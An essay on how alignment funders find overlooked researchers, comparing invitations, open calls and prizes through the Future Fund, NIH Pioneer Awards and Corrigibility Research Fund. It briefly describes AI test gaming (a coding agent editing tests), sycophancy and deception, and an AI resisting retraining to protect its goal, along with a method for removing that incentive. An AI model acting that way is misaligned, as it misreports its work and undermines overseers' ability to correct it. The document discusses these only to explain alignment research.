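# Open calls, invitations and prizes as ways to find overlooked alignment researchers

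## Invitations, open calls and prizes, and where each loses people

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. The British government runs one of the field's larger funds. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by its AI Security Institute, describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Some of the failures already appear in ordinary products. The foundation Schmidt Sciences lists sycophancy (a chatbot flatters a user it ought to correct), deception, and specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its goal but not its purpose, as when a coding agent edits the test instead of fixing the program.

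AI companies do much of this research themselves and, like governments and philanthropists, pay for some of it elsewhere. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the institute's international fund. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support conceptual work that people can do outside the big laboratories. A funder can invite researchers it has chosen, publish an open call for applications, or offer a prize for solving a problem, and each method misses different people.

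### Why funders suspect that they miss people

The field is small but growing fast. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and classed 0.5% of the 2020 papers and 6.4% of the 2025 papers as AI safety. That category includes misuse and security as well as alignment, so alignment's share is smaller.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 table of eleven funders, lists roughly $550 million for 2025, including about $400 million from Coefficient, with some sums possibly counted twice. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Researchers its staff have never come across have few other large funders to try.

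Geography also excludes people. *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and points out that a mid-career engineer with a settled life elsewhere often cannot move, even if convinced that the work matters. Online discussion is just as concentrated. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many alignment researchers publish first on the web forum LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that his response to a stranger is "Well, now I have to vet you," whereas he can skip most of the vetting for someone he already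 knows.

In *What holds AI safety together*, social science PhD students tried to map these ties by tracing co-authorship through 200 papers by 1,815 people at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. But the students picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark work and following reading lists and forum posts, so a researcher with no ties to that world would have had little chance of being included. The figure therefore shows how closely connected people inside the field are, but doesn't help estimate how many able people are outside it.

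There may be hardly any overlooked researchers to find. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), which reports on the shortage of people qualified to audit AI companies, quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one." If the field lacks skill, a wider search will turn up little and the money would do more good in training. Application numbers are weak evidence against this view. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats an estimate that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. If one in twenty of those it turned down could have done strong work, that would be about a hundred people from a single programme. The argument for searching harder depends on the real fraction, which nobody has published.

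### Who moves first, and who pays for wasted work

In an **invitation**, the funder or someone acting for it decides whom to approach, and nobody can apply unasked. The funder may ask trusted people for nominations or send out scouts. It may also use regrantors, people outside its staff who each get a budget to give to researchers they find. The platform Manifund makes many of its grants this way. The funder pays before the work is done, so it bears the loss if the research fails, while the candidate risks little more than the time spent on a few conversations.

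Searching for people also takes up the funder's staff time. In the May 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff wrote that devising a new project and headhunting a founder for it takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals. Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room for this work. The same staff member expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. In grants of $50,000, which might support one researcher for some months, that would be 600 grants, with about three working hours for each. A large funder that goes looking for people will therefore tend to look for founders who can use millions of dollars rather than a lone researcher in an unfamiliar city.

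An **open call** is a published application form through which anyone eligible can ask for money or a place before doing the work. The researcher makes the first move. The funder still pays up front and bears the loss if the research fails, but both sides lose time in the selection. Rejected applicants have spent days writing proposals, and reviewers have spent hours reading them.

In a **prize contest**, the funder publishes a problem and afterwards pays for the entries it judges best or good enough. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), by Challenge Works, which designs prizes for a living, calls this a "pull" mechanism and counts it as an advantage that the funder pays only for success. This does protect the funder's money, but it moves the risk to the entrants, who have worked for nothing if they lose. A **retroactive prize** rewards work that already exists and requires no entry, so people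 can win one without having heard of it. But the funder has to come across the work, so a retroactive prize is likely to miss much the same people as an invitation.

### Overlooked, compared with what?

An overlooked researcher here means someone able to do strong alignment research whom the funder would not have found or funded through its usual contacts. This definition depends on what would have happened without the call, scout or prize, which nobody observes directly.

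Researchers who are well known in their own field can still be overlooked as alignment researchers. The Alignment Project's first grantees included Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Both hold named chairs, but they may still have been overlooked if no alignment funder would have thought to contact economic theorists. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in AI. Funders in the field would have known of him without an application, though the particular project may have needed the money.

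It is easy to confuse an unfunded project with an overlooked researcher, but well-known people can have unfunded projects too. In the terms of a separate grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute says it wants research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding." This criterion tests whether the project depends on the grant, but not whether the funder already knew the researcher. It also relies on the word of applicants, who have an incentive to say they need the money.

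Funders can count applicants, countries and first-time grantees. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded 60 projects. These counts are good signs of breadth, but all of them could rise without the funder finding a single overlooked researcher. An applicant from a newly represented country may have been writing papers with the funder's advisers for years, and a first-time grantee may have had another offer on the way. The counts can also understate a funder's success, because someone who lives near a funder's office in Berkeley but knows nobody there is overlooked, yet adds no new country. A funder could get a more accurate measure with little effort by asking its usual contacts for names before applications open, sealing the list, and later counting the winners who were not on it.

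### A chain of three chances

Whichever channel a funder uses, an able person has to get through three stages:

*chance of being found = chance of hearing × chance of entering once aware × chance of being chosen once entered*

The first factor is reach, which includes hearing in time. The second reflects self-selection, the difference between those who hear and those who enter. The third reflects reviewer selection, the difference between those who enter and those the judges pick. For an invitation, "hearing" means that a scout has the person's name and gets in touch, and "entering" means saying yes, so much of the selection happens before the first email. The formula holds by definition, as long as each chance is calculated only among people who passed the previous stage. Because the chances multiply, if each is one half, only one person in eight gets through all three stages.

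Contacts presumably matter most for hearing about an opportunity, especially with invitations, where people without contacts don't make the list. They should matter for open calls too, because the application windows are short; cleverhack warned that by October 2026 many programmes had already closed applications for the coming winter.

Entering takes spare time, and a prize contest takes the most, because entrants do the research before seeing any money. Someone with a full-time job and small children may be interested but not enter. Entering also takes confidence. People who doubt that they belong in a field hold back from applying, including some who are wrong to doubt it, and contests put off people who dislike being ranked against others. An invitation should lose fewer people here, because the recipient learns that somebody thinks they could do the work.

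At the selection stage, an open call favours people who write good proposals, a skill that professors practise every year and self-taught engineers may never have needed. Judges may also favour applicants who share their training and their idea of what the problem is, though how much they do so is a question for experiments. Blind review, in which judges do not see who wrote an entry, hides applicants' names but not their vocabulary, which can still show their training. A contest leaves little room for either bias if a computer can check the answers, but much more if it asks for essays.

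Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people could do strong alignment research and 100 of them are inside a funder's network. The funder tries each channel separately. People who could not do the work also apply or come up in the search, and reviewers have to spend time on them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that reviewers never pick any of these people by mistake, which makes all three channels look better than they would in practice.

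| Invented figures | Invitation | Open call | Prize contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the network (100): hear, enter, chosen | 75%, 80%, 60% | 90%, 50%, 60% | 90%, 20%, 50% |
| **Found inside** | **36** | **27** | **9** |
| Outside the network (900): hear, enter, chosen | 4%, 50%, 50% | 40%, 25%, 20% | 40%, 10%, 50% |
| **Found outside** | **9** | **18** | **18** |
| People or entries to assess, able or not | 150 | 1,000 | 300 |
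| Reviewer hours on each | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Total reviewer hours | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Hours per person found | 33 | 44 | 67 |
| Hours per outsider found | 167 | 111 | 100 |

Invitations and the open call each find 45 people, but the open call finds twice as many outsiders. Invitations take the fewest reviewer hours per person found but the most per outsider. A funder that tracked only hours per person found would reasonably conclude that it should stick to people it knows.

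Counting reviewer hours also leaves out the time applicants and contestants spend. If an application takes 10 hours to write and a contest entry takes 80, the 955 rejected applicants spent about 9,600 hours in total, and the 273 losing contestants spent nearly 22,000.

The open call and the contest each find 18 able outsiders but lose the others at different stages. In the open call, 90 able outsiders apply and the reviewers turn away 72. More publicity would help only a little, because even if all 900 heard about the call, the funder would find 45 and have many more applications to review. If the reviewers instead chose outsiders at the 60% rate they apply to insiders, the funder would find 54 with no extra applications, assuming it had the money for them. In the contest, only 36 able outsiders enter, so even perfect judging could not find more than 36. The funder would do better to work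 on why the other 324 who heard about the contest stayed away, and paying people for some of their time might be a start.

Being outside the network is also a rough proxy for being overlooked. In the invitation column, the funder never approaches 25 of its 100 insiders, and an open call might find some of them. Some of the outsiders would have found another funder within the year.

No funder knows how many able people there are, so nobody can fill in the whole table with real data. A funder that runs two channels at the same time can at least compare the bottom rows. The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran an open call alongside a group of invited grantmakers.

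## The Future Fund's trial of an open call beside invited grantmakers

The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and financed mostly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). Its team included William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a comment under *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), he wrote that the two funders had very similar worldviews, but that he hoped new ways of finding projects would lead to some that would not have happened otherwise.

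Four months later, the team published its first results in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). It reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, made through an open call, regrantors and the fund's own staff. The fund did not assign researchers to these channels at random, so this was not an experiment, but few funders have run an open call alongside invited grantmakers and published figures for both.

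### The open call

The call opened on 28 February 2022 and closed three weeks later. The staff published their areas of interest with a list of projects they wanted someone to start, kept the application form short, and advertised on Twitter. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and approved 69 of them, about 4%, for roughly $27 million.

A first reviewer scored each application out of ten, and the staff and their advisers then spent most of their time on the borderline cases. Some 43% of applications scored at least 4, which meant that funding was plausible, and the fund approved 9% of those. Only 20% scored at least 6, which meant that the proposal deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund approved 18% of those. These roughly 340 applications produced around 60 of the 69 grants, while the 970 or so that scored below 4 produced a handful at most. A low score from the first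 reviewer therefore almost ruled out funding, and an able outsider whose proposal struck that reviewer as odd would rarely have got any further.

The fund aimed to decide most cases within 14 days and largely did so. About 12% took longer, some because they came from fields the staff knew less well. One of the staff's most common complaints was that proposals were too vague, and they much preferred a first draft or a prototype to an abstract description. People already in the fund's network were presumably more likely to know this.

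### Regranting

*Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* says the fund gave budgets to outsiders, called regrantors, because large funders "aren't always aware of the best opportunities." The program started with about 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April. Each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away, and the fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. About 60 other people could recommend grants through a quick form but had no budget. The fund assigned people to the two versions partly at random.

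A regrantor who found a promising person or project sent the fund a recommendation. The staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and otherwise leaned towards approving it. They usually replied within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them extra if it later supported a project they had started. By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million.

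One of these grants went to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, liked it, and wrote to offer him money to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm's offer. An open call could have missed him, since he would have had to hear of it and see himself as a candidate before the firm's deadline. But many able people, unlike Leach, have not published anything that a scout could find.

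Such quick decisions worried some people. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), Beckstead accepted that concerns about spending too fast and with too little oversight were reasonable.

### Where the money went

The staff also made 25 grants and investments of their own, worth about $73 million, more than the other two channels combined. Around $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers (Fortune, 2022). The staff had expected the best of these projects to get funding anyway, so this channel did little to search for overlooked people.

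| | Regrantors | Open call | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average | $185,000 | $391,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| AI grants | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| AI total | $11M | $5M | $5M |
| Average AI grant | $183,000 | $333,000 | $5M |

The averages are approximate because the fund rounded its totals to the nearest million. Most regrants were also smaller than the average. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant. If the fund counted it under AI, as its description suggests, the other 59 AI regrants averaged only about $100,000. More than 20 regrants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid for university students to spend a summer on study or research, mostly in AI safety.

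This explains part of the gap between 60 AI grants and 15. Regrantors could fund a student for a summer with almost no staff time, whereas the open call mostly funded projects costing $50,000 or more. Small grants are a sensible way to try out people without a track record, and the open call hardly attempted this. But a student who receives a summer stipend may not become a researcher, so the number of grants is weak evidence of how many strong researchers each channel found.

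### What the fund concluded

Beckstead and his colleagues favoured regranting. They thought they would not have known about most of the opportunities the regrantors funded, and that these grants were about as good as their others. They would probably have been happy to make roughly 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Because the average regrant was less than half the size of the average open-call grant, it took less than a quarter as much staff time per grant.

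The open call disappointed the Future Fund's staff. They had hoped to hear from people in neighbouring circles, such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, but few applied. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the effective altruism community. The call did prompt some ambitious proposals from that community, but the staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent, and they shelved plans for another round until they could run it more efficiently. They also withdrew a public form on which anyone could recommend a grant, because they had learned less from it than they hoped.

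Biosecurity was an exception. The open call brought in projects the fund might not otherwise have considered, including work on protective equipment at Virginia Tech and on sterilising pathogens at the University of Ottawa. This was probably because engineers and biologists could propose something close to what they already did. In 2022, fewer fields had existing work that close to alignment, and Beckstead and colleagues named only one comparable alignment grant.

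### Lionel Levine

That grant was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It made up about 30% of the open call's AI funding.

Levine stayed in the field. In December 2023 he gave a talk, *Math (education) for AI safety*, about getting mathematics students to think through the ethics of the technology many of them would go on to build. In October 2024 he spoke to mathematicians at the Newton Institute in Cambridge about what they could contribute. The abstract of that talk, *Math for AI Safety*, uses a running example from the theory of random processes. He also taught a course at Cornell, and Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, lists his lecture notes as a suggested resource.

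His main alignment paper so far is about measuring the values that AI models display. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, a team of five at Cornell with Levine as the last author, had language models answer everyday questions and then judge one another's answers against a written description of some value, such as kindness. The judges did not know which model had written what. The difficulty is deciding how much to trust each judge, and the team gave more weight to models that themselves scored well:

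*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is model *j*'s score and *T*ᵢⱼ is how far judge *i* favours model *j*'s answers. A standard theorem about matrices guarantees exactly one solution once the scores are made to add up to 1, even though the definition looks circular. As a check, the team applied the method to 15 models answering graduate-level science questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, compared with an average of about 52 for a random order. This supports the scores on values only indirectly, because kindness has no correct answers to check against. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

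Levine has also brought in other people. In spring 2026 he was mentoring four projects with eleven participants at Cornell's Math+AI laboratory, including one on inferring what motivates an AI agent from how it behaves when its surroundings change. Two of his *EigenBench* co-authors were also mentoring projects there. His views differ from those of most AI companies. In a February 2026 talk, *Measuring AI Values*, he argued that making AI do what its developers intend is extremely hard and would not be enough for a good future, and that the best course is to agree not to build superhuman AI at all. A funder relying on scouts who share its outlook might well have passed over someone with these views, although Levine may not have held them when he applied.

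It is uncertain how much credit the open call deserves for this. Levine must already have wanted to work on alignment when he applied. Cornell did not respond when Howcroft asked about the fund's grants, and it is unclear how much of the $1.5 million arrived. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a separate grant of $342,645 for his alignment work, and *EigenBench* acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support but does not mention the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy might have found him without the call. Still, he is a good example of an applicant an open call can attract, an established academic from another field with students to bring along.

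### How fair the comparison was

The fund judged regrants by whether it would otherwise have known about the opportunity, but judged open-call applicants by whether they came from outside its fields and its community. An undergraduate in a university effective altruism group would be unknown to the fund but already part of its community. Both findings could therefore be true even if the two channels reached the same kinds of people. The first test is better for finding overlooked researchers, but the fund did not publish how many of its 69 open-call grantees it would not otherwise have known about.

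The call was also too short to show much about outsiders. A commenter on the June report, Locke_USA, doubted that three weeks was enough for people with full-time jobs and no ties to effective altruism to work out a fundable idea, and argued that the result should hardly change anyone's mind about whether such people exist. Another, Minh Nguyen, heard of the fund only in mid-April, several weeks after the deadline, despite having links to effective altruism and following Bankman-Fried on Twitter. That is one person's experience, but if someone with those connections missed the news, a great many people without them probably did too. The fund had good evidence that few promising outsiders applied within three weeks, but very little about how many would have applied with three months' notice.

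The staff's figures left out the time that regrantors and applicants spent. If the open call took the staff 2,000 hours, or a little over an hour per application, then at half as much time per dollar, the regrants would have taken them about 1,150 hours. The regrantors could have spent another 1,150 hours between them, or about seven hours on each grant, before regranting became as slow per dollar as the open call. Reading a stranger's work, talking to them and checking references could easily take seven hours. Funding a friend whose abilities the regrantor already knows takes far less, so regranting saves the most time when regrantors do the least searching. Applicants' time counts against the open call. If the 1,600 or so people it turned down spent three hours each, they lost nearly 5,000 hours in total.

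More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June. If there were about 100 regrantors, fewer than 50 had made all 168 grants, and some of those had already used up their budgets and received more. The trial is therefore better evidence about a few dozen active people than about regranting in general. A funder copying it could expect many regrantors to make no grants at first, and would have reason to worry about whom the active ones know.

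The fund also kept the list of regrantors private. Commenters on the report mostly thought this wise, since a public list would bring many requests and tempt people to flatter anyone on it. But it left researchers whom no regrantor knew with nobody to write to. One commenter, Gavin, pointed out that the open call had made up for this, and asked how the fund would find such people without it.

Another commenter suggested the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that takes applications from anyone, as a way in for such people. It had its own reputation for repeatedly funding similar people, and its report on grants from late 2021 partly supports this. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe new grants for the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, both of whom the fund had supported before, and for an apprentice of Wentworth's about whom they had little information. References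 from people they knew supported several other grants. Yet they also paid for a doctoral student at Columbia whose new supervisor had no grant to support him, and for a professor in New Zealand to study which islands might survive a nuclear winter. They funded a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines too, but worried that people without a background in effective altruism or AI safety might not stay in the field. Excluding applications it rejected at once, the fund accepted 54%, but without the rejected applicants' identities, one cannot tell whether strangers fared worse than people the grantmakers knew.

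The Future Fund evaluated its own trial within months, before most grantees had produced anything, and its staff admitted that it was too early to tell whether the new projects were any good. They also had a reason to prefer whichever channel took less of their time, since they had just worked through 1,700 applications in a few weeks.

### After the collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team resigned the same day, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Grantees still waiting for their money found that they, as well as the funder, had been taking a risk. Howcroft describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, but he couldn't, and he left on 1 February.

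Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law can force the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Some also felt uneasy about keeping what might be the proceeds of fraud. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, concluded that its $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors and said it would return the money, according to a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki.

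The collapse also ended the fund's plan to review regranting systematically once the trial finished that autumn. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June report, had suggested two ways to do this. The fund could compare applications that scored just above its cut-off with those just below, or use the partly random choice of regrantors to see what sort of person makes better grants. Either way, someone would have had to check a few years later what had become of everyone, including the people the fund had turned down.

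## Nominations and scouting at the NIH and the Corrigibility Research Fund

An invitation requires that someone already know of the researcher, as the Future Fund's regrantor knew of Braden Leach from his paper. The funder hears only about people its nominators know or its scouts have read, and only if they come to mind. A nominator who knows 500 researchers and must suggest three by Friday will leave out 497, and she is unlikely to choose at random.

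Public nominations ought to help, since thousands of nominators know far more people than a few dozen regrantors. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, tried this in 2004 and hired outside evaluators to follow what happened.

### The first Pioneer Awards

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award pays a scientist up to $500,000 a year for five years to pursue ideas too risky for the usual grant committees. In the first year, anyone could nominate a scientist, and scientists could nominate themselves, so the award was part invitation and part open call. The evaluation *FY 2004–2008 NIH Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2010) reports 1,331 nominations. Staff removed the ineligible ones, and outside reviewers voted yes or no on the remaining 936. The NIH then invited 245 people to write a full application, interviewed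 22 and gave awards to nine, all of them men.

Molly Carnes, a physician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suspected that the process might be biased against women. She raised the question with Geller and other colleagues in *NIH Director's Pioneer Awards* (2005), and gave the figures for each stage in a later talk, *Gender Bias in Scientific Review*.

Nine men out of nine is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because if a quarter of equally good candidates are women, nine random picks will include no women about 7% of the time. The earlier stages provide stronger evidence. Women held about 23% of NIH grants at the time but made up 20% of the nominees, 13% of those invited to apply and 10% of the finalists. By Carnes's tests, the first two drops were too large to put down to chance. The last two could easily have been luck, because only about two of the finalists were women.

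### What the NIH changed

For 2005 the NIH switched to accepting only self-nominations. It also rewrote the announcement, replacing the 2004 call for "aggressive risk-taking" with one for "pioneering approaches". The NIH now encouraged women, members of under-represented groups, and early- and mid-career scientists to nominate themselves.

The NIH also changed its reviewers and their instructions. According to Lal and colleagues, it had recruited the first reviewers in a hurry and ended up with a group that was mostly white, male and senior. Finding reviewers through contacts has the same weakness as finding grantees that way. The next group of reviewers included far more women. The NIH dropped "scientific leadership" as a criterion because reviewers found it subjective, and told them to judge the proposed research as well as the person.

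| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,331 | 833 | 469 |
| Women among nominees | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Women among interviewees | 10% | 35% | 28% |
| Women among winners | 0 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Women among reviewers | 4 of 64 | 28 of 64 | 32 of 79 |

The data on nominations and the numbers of awards come from Lal and colleagues. The other data come from Carnes, who counted 14 awards in 2005, while the NIH counted 13.

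The figures give little support to the idea that outside nominators had been overlooking women and that self-nomination fixed this. A change in who may nominate should show up mainly among the nominees, and women's share of those rose only from 20% to 26%. The number of women nominated fell from about 266 to about 217, and their share rose because the number of men fell faster. In 2006, under the same rule, the number of women fell again, to about 122. Part of the decline may therefore have come from the novelty wearing off, or from scientists noticing how few awards there were.

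The bigger change came after nomination. In 2004, about 0.8% of the women nominated reached the interview, compared with 1.8% of the men. In 2005, 3.2% of the women and 2.1% of the men did. Women's chances roughly quadrupled while men's barely changed, which suggests that the reviewers, or the instructions they worked from, mattered more than who had nominated the candidates. Only two women were interviewed in the first year and seven in the second, so the true change could be much smaller.

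Even a large, real change would not show which reform had worked, because the NIH introduced clearer criteria, more women reviewers, new wording and self-nomination in the same round. Carnes points to laboratory studies suggesting that several of these reforms could work. In one, 48 people rated a man and a woman in a traditionally male job. When the description made clear how well each had performed, the raters found them equally competent, but when it was vague they rated the man higher. This is a reason to avoid a criterion as vague as potential for leadership. The women who nominated themselves in 2005 may also have been stronger candidates than the larger group of the year before, so fair reviewers would have picked more of them anyway. The NIH could easily have tested the new criteria by giving half its reviewers the old ones.

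Carnes's own group did not expect the reforms to work so well. WISELI's *Insights from Social Science Research on Achieving Academic Awards and Honors* (2005), a talk from the Wisconsin institute that publishes Carnes's work on women in science, criticized the changes as having no basis in social science. It cited an experiment that gave good reason to worry about self-nomination in particular, in which people avoided choosing self-promoting women as partners for a game. By 2007, Carnes was praising the NIH for following the evidence.

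Luck also played a part in the second year, 2005. With women making up a quarter of the candidates, a random draw of 13 winners would include six or more women about 8% of the time, which makes the 2005 result about as unusual as the 2004 one. Lal and colleagues found that over the five years from 2004 to 2008, women made up a quarter of both the candidates and the winners. The bad result in the first round and the good result in the second were both partly noise.

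### Mostly the same universities

Letting people nominate themselves did broaden the award in some ways. Among candidates whose ethnic background the evaluators knew, the share from minorities rose from about 10% in 2004 to about 20% afterwards. Reviewers also favoured younger scientists. Half of the candidates had more than 20 years' experience, but only about 30% of the interviewees and winners did.

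Ten institutions, including Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, supplied a little over a quarter of the candidates and almost half of the winners. About 83% of the winners thought it unlikely that anyone else would have funded their project, and they may well have been right. But 50 of the 63 awards went to people who had already received NIH money in the previous five years. The award seems to have been better at finding unfunded projects than overlooked people.

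The people who ran the award noticed this and distinguished two sorts of pioneer: the "tinkerer in the garage" who takes risks and often fails, and the star of a field who has trained with the best people in the best places. Programme leaders and reviewers broadly agreed that the award attracted the stars. Two-fifths of the reviewers the evaluators interviewed said most applications looked like those the NIH received for its ordinary grants.

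After four years of self-nomination at the NIH, the evaluators Lal and colleagues recommended that the agency also look for unconventional scientists who might never apply, perhaps by hiring programme managers to find them, as the Office of Naval Research had done. Whether these scouts would find anyone new depends on what the NIH asks them to look for.

### Asking for a different kind of name

Nominators may leave someone out because they do not know the person, or because they know the person but think of somebody else first. An experiment in Malawi separated these two causes. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), the economists Lori Beaman, Niall Keleher and Jeremy Magruder worked with an organisation that was hiring survey interviewers. They offered each applicant a fee to refer someone else for the job. Applicants were randomly assigned to refer a man, a woman, or a person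 of either sex.

Men who could name anyone named few women, while women with the same choice named women more often. Men who were required to name a woman found qualified ones. They already knew suitable women but did not put them forward until asked.

Applicants were randomly assigned their instructions, so this is much firmer evidence than the Pioneer Award's before-and-after figures. But interviewing households in Malawi is very different from alignment research, and candidates for that job are easier to judge. A researcher in Berkeley may also not know any able people in Lagos, whatever instructions they receive. Still, a funder that asks its contacts for "the best people you know" can easily add a request for somebody good who has never had a grant, or who works outside the field's usual cities. If the people named are as strong as those suggested without restrictions, the funder has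 been missing good candidates its contacts already knew.

### A fund that gives prizes for what it reads

The Corrigibility Research Fund scouts for researchers by reading their work. A corrigible AI does not try to stop people from changing its goals or shutting it down. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 that year for research on corrigibility, about half in ordinary grants and half in retroactive prizes. The money came from Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, hosts the fund, and Max Harms runs it unpaid. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field.

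Nobody has to apply for the prizes. Harms said he would watch LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, arXiv and "elsewhere", and invited people to email him about work he should see, including their own. He made the first awards, $27,000 to six researchers, in July 2026. At about that time he wrote in a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that he had received three emails about prizes, so he had presumably found most of the work himself. He awarded another $48,000 in September. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) wrote that the two rounds had gone to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, and that he hoped to award more than $60,000 in December.

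Harms chose the winners alone, and he deliberately tried not to reward the people everyone in the field already knows. He named seven people he had passed over despite their major contributions, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, because he thought a modest sum would do more for researchers who had not yet "made it". He also excluded his colleagues at MIRI. Such exclusions are an unusually direct way to stop a small fund from paying the scout's friends and heroes, but they only move the money further down the scout's reading list and don't help researchers who aren't on it.

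The first winner he listed, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, received $14,000 for a method of giving an AI almost any goal in a corrigible form. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the problem that an AI with a half-learned goal has a reason to resist further training, since changing the goal would usually make the present one harder to achieve. If an AI expects a reward of 10 for keeping its present goal and 4 if its developers change it, it would give up as much as 6 to prevent the change. Hudson has the AI predict how much reward it would get if it could block the change without giving anything up, then gives it that amount for accepting the change. The AI now gets 10 either way, and since resisting usually takes some effort, it has nothing to gain by resisting.

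Harms did not think any of the past year's papers was a huge leap, but called *Corrigibility Transformation* perhaps the clearest advance. *Corrigibility Transformation* had been public since October 2025 and was a poster at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so the conference's reviewers had already read and approved it. The prize may not have discovered an overlooked researcher, but Hudson may still have had trouble finding money for this kind of work, which few funders support, and a prize can help with that.

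### Who has to wait for a prize

Retroactive prizes suit people who do good work but dislike asking for money. They can also reward someone whose proposal a funder would have rejected, because the funder no longer has to guess whether the idea will work. Harms also set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility. This is reassuring in a fund with one judge, since a scout is most likely to overlook people who think he is wrong.

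But Harms can only read finished work, which rules out an engineer with no free evenings or a student still looking for a topic. People who publish in another language or in another discipline's journals depend on a reader to send him the link. Harms has said he would consider work that never mentions corrigibility if it comes close enough to the subject. That helps researchers who use different vocabulary, but only if their work reaches him.

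Prizes could draw such people in by giving them something to aim for. The July awards cannot have done this, because the winners had finished their work before they could have known about the money. Harms wants the prizes to become "regular, predictable, and large" so that researchers plan for them. The first two rounds paid an average of only about $3,000 per researcher, which is a welcome bonus for someone with a salary but not enough to cover rent during a three-month project. A newcomer would also risk winning nothing, or the fund running out of money first.

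The fund addresses this by letting people take a grant to begin a project and compete for a prize once they have finished it. Harms would also like investors to pay researchers in advance in return for a share of any later prize, so that the investor carries the risk. This would most help researchers who have neither savings nor contacts, provided that investors are willing to consider strangers. If investors backed only people with a reputation, unknown researchers would again be overlooked, this time before the prize stage.

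### The same fund's application round

The grants offer a rare chance to compare what one person finds by reading with what he finds by inviting applications. The first round closed on 23 August 2026. Harms received more than 100 applications for a total of about $2.5 million, and according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* he made eight grants worth $132,000. He thought many more applicants deserved funding.

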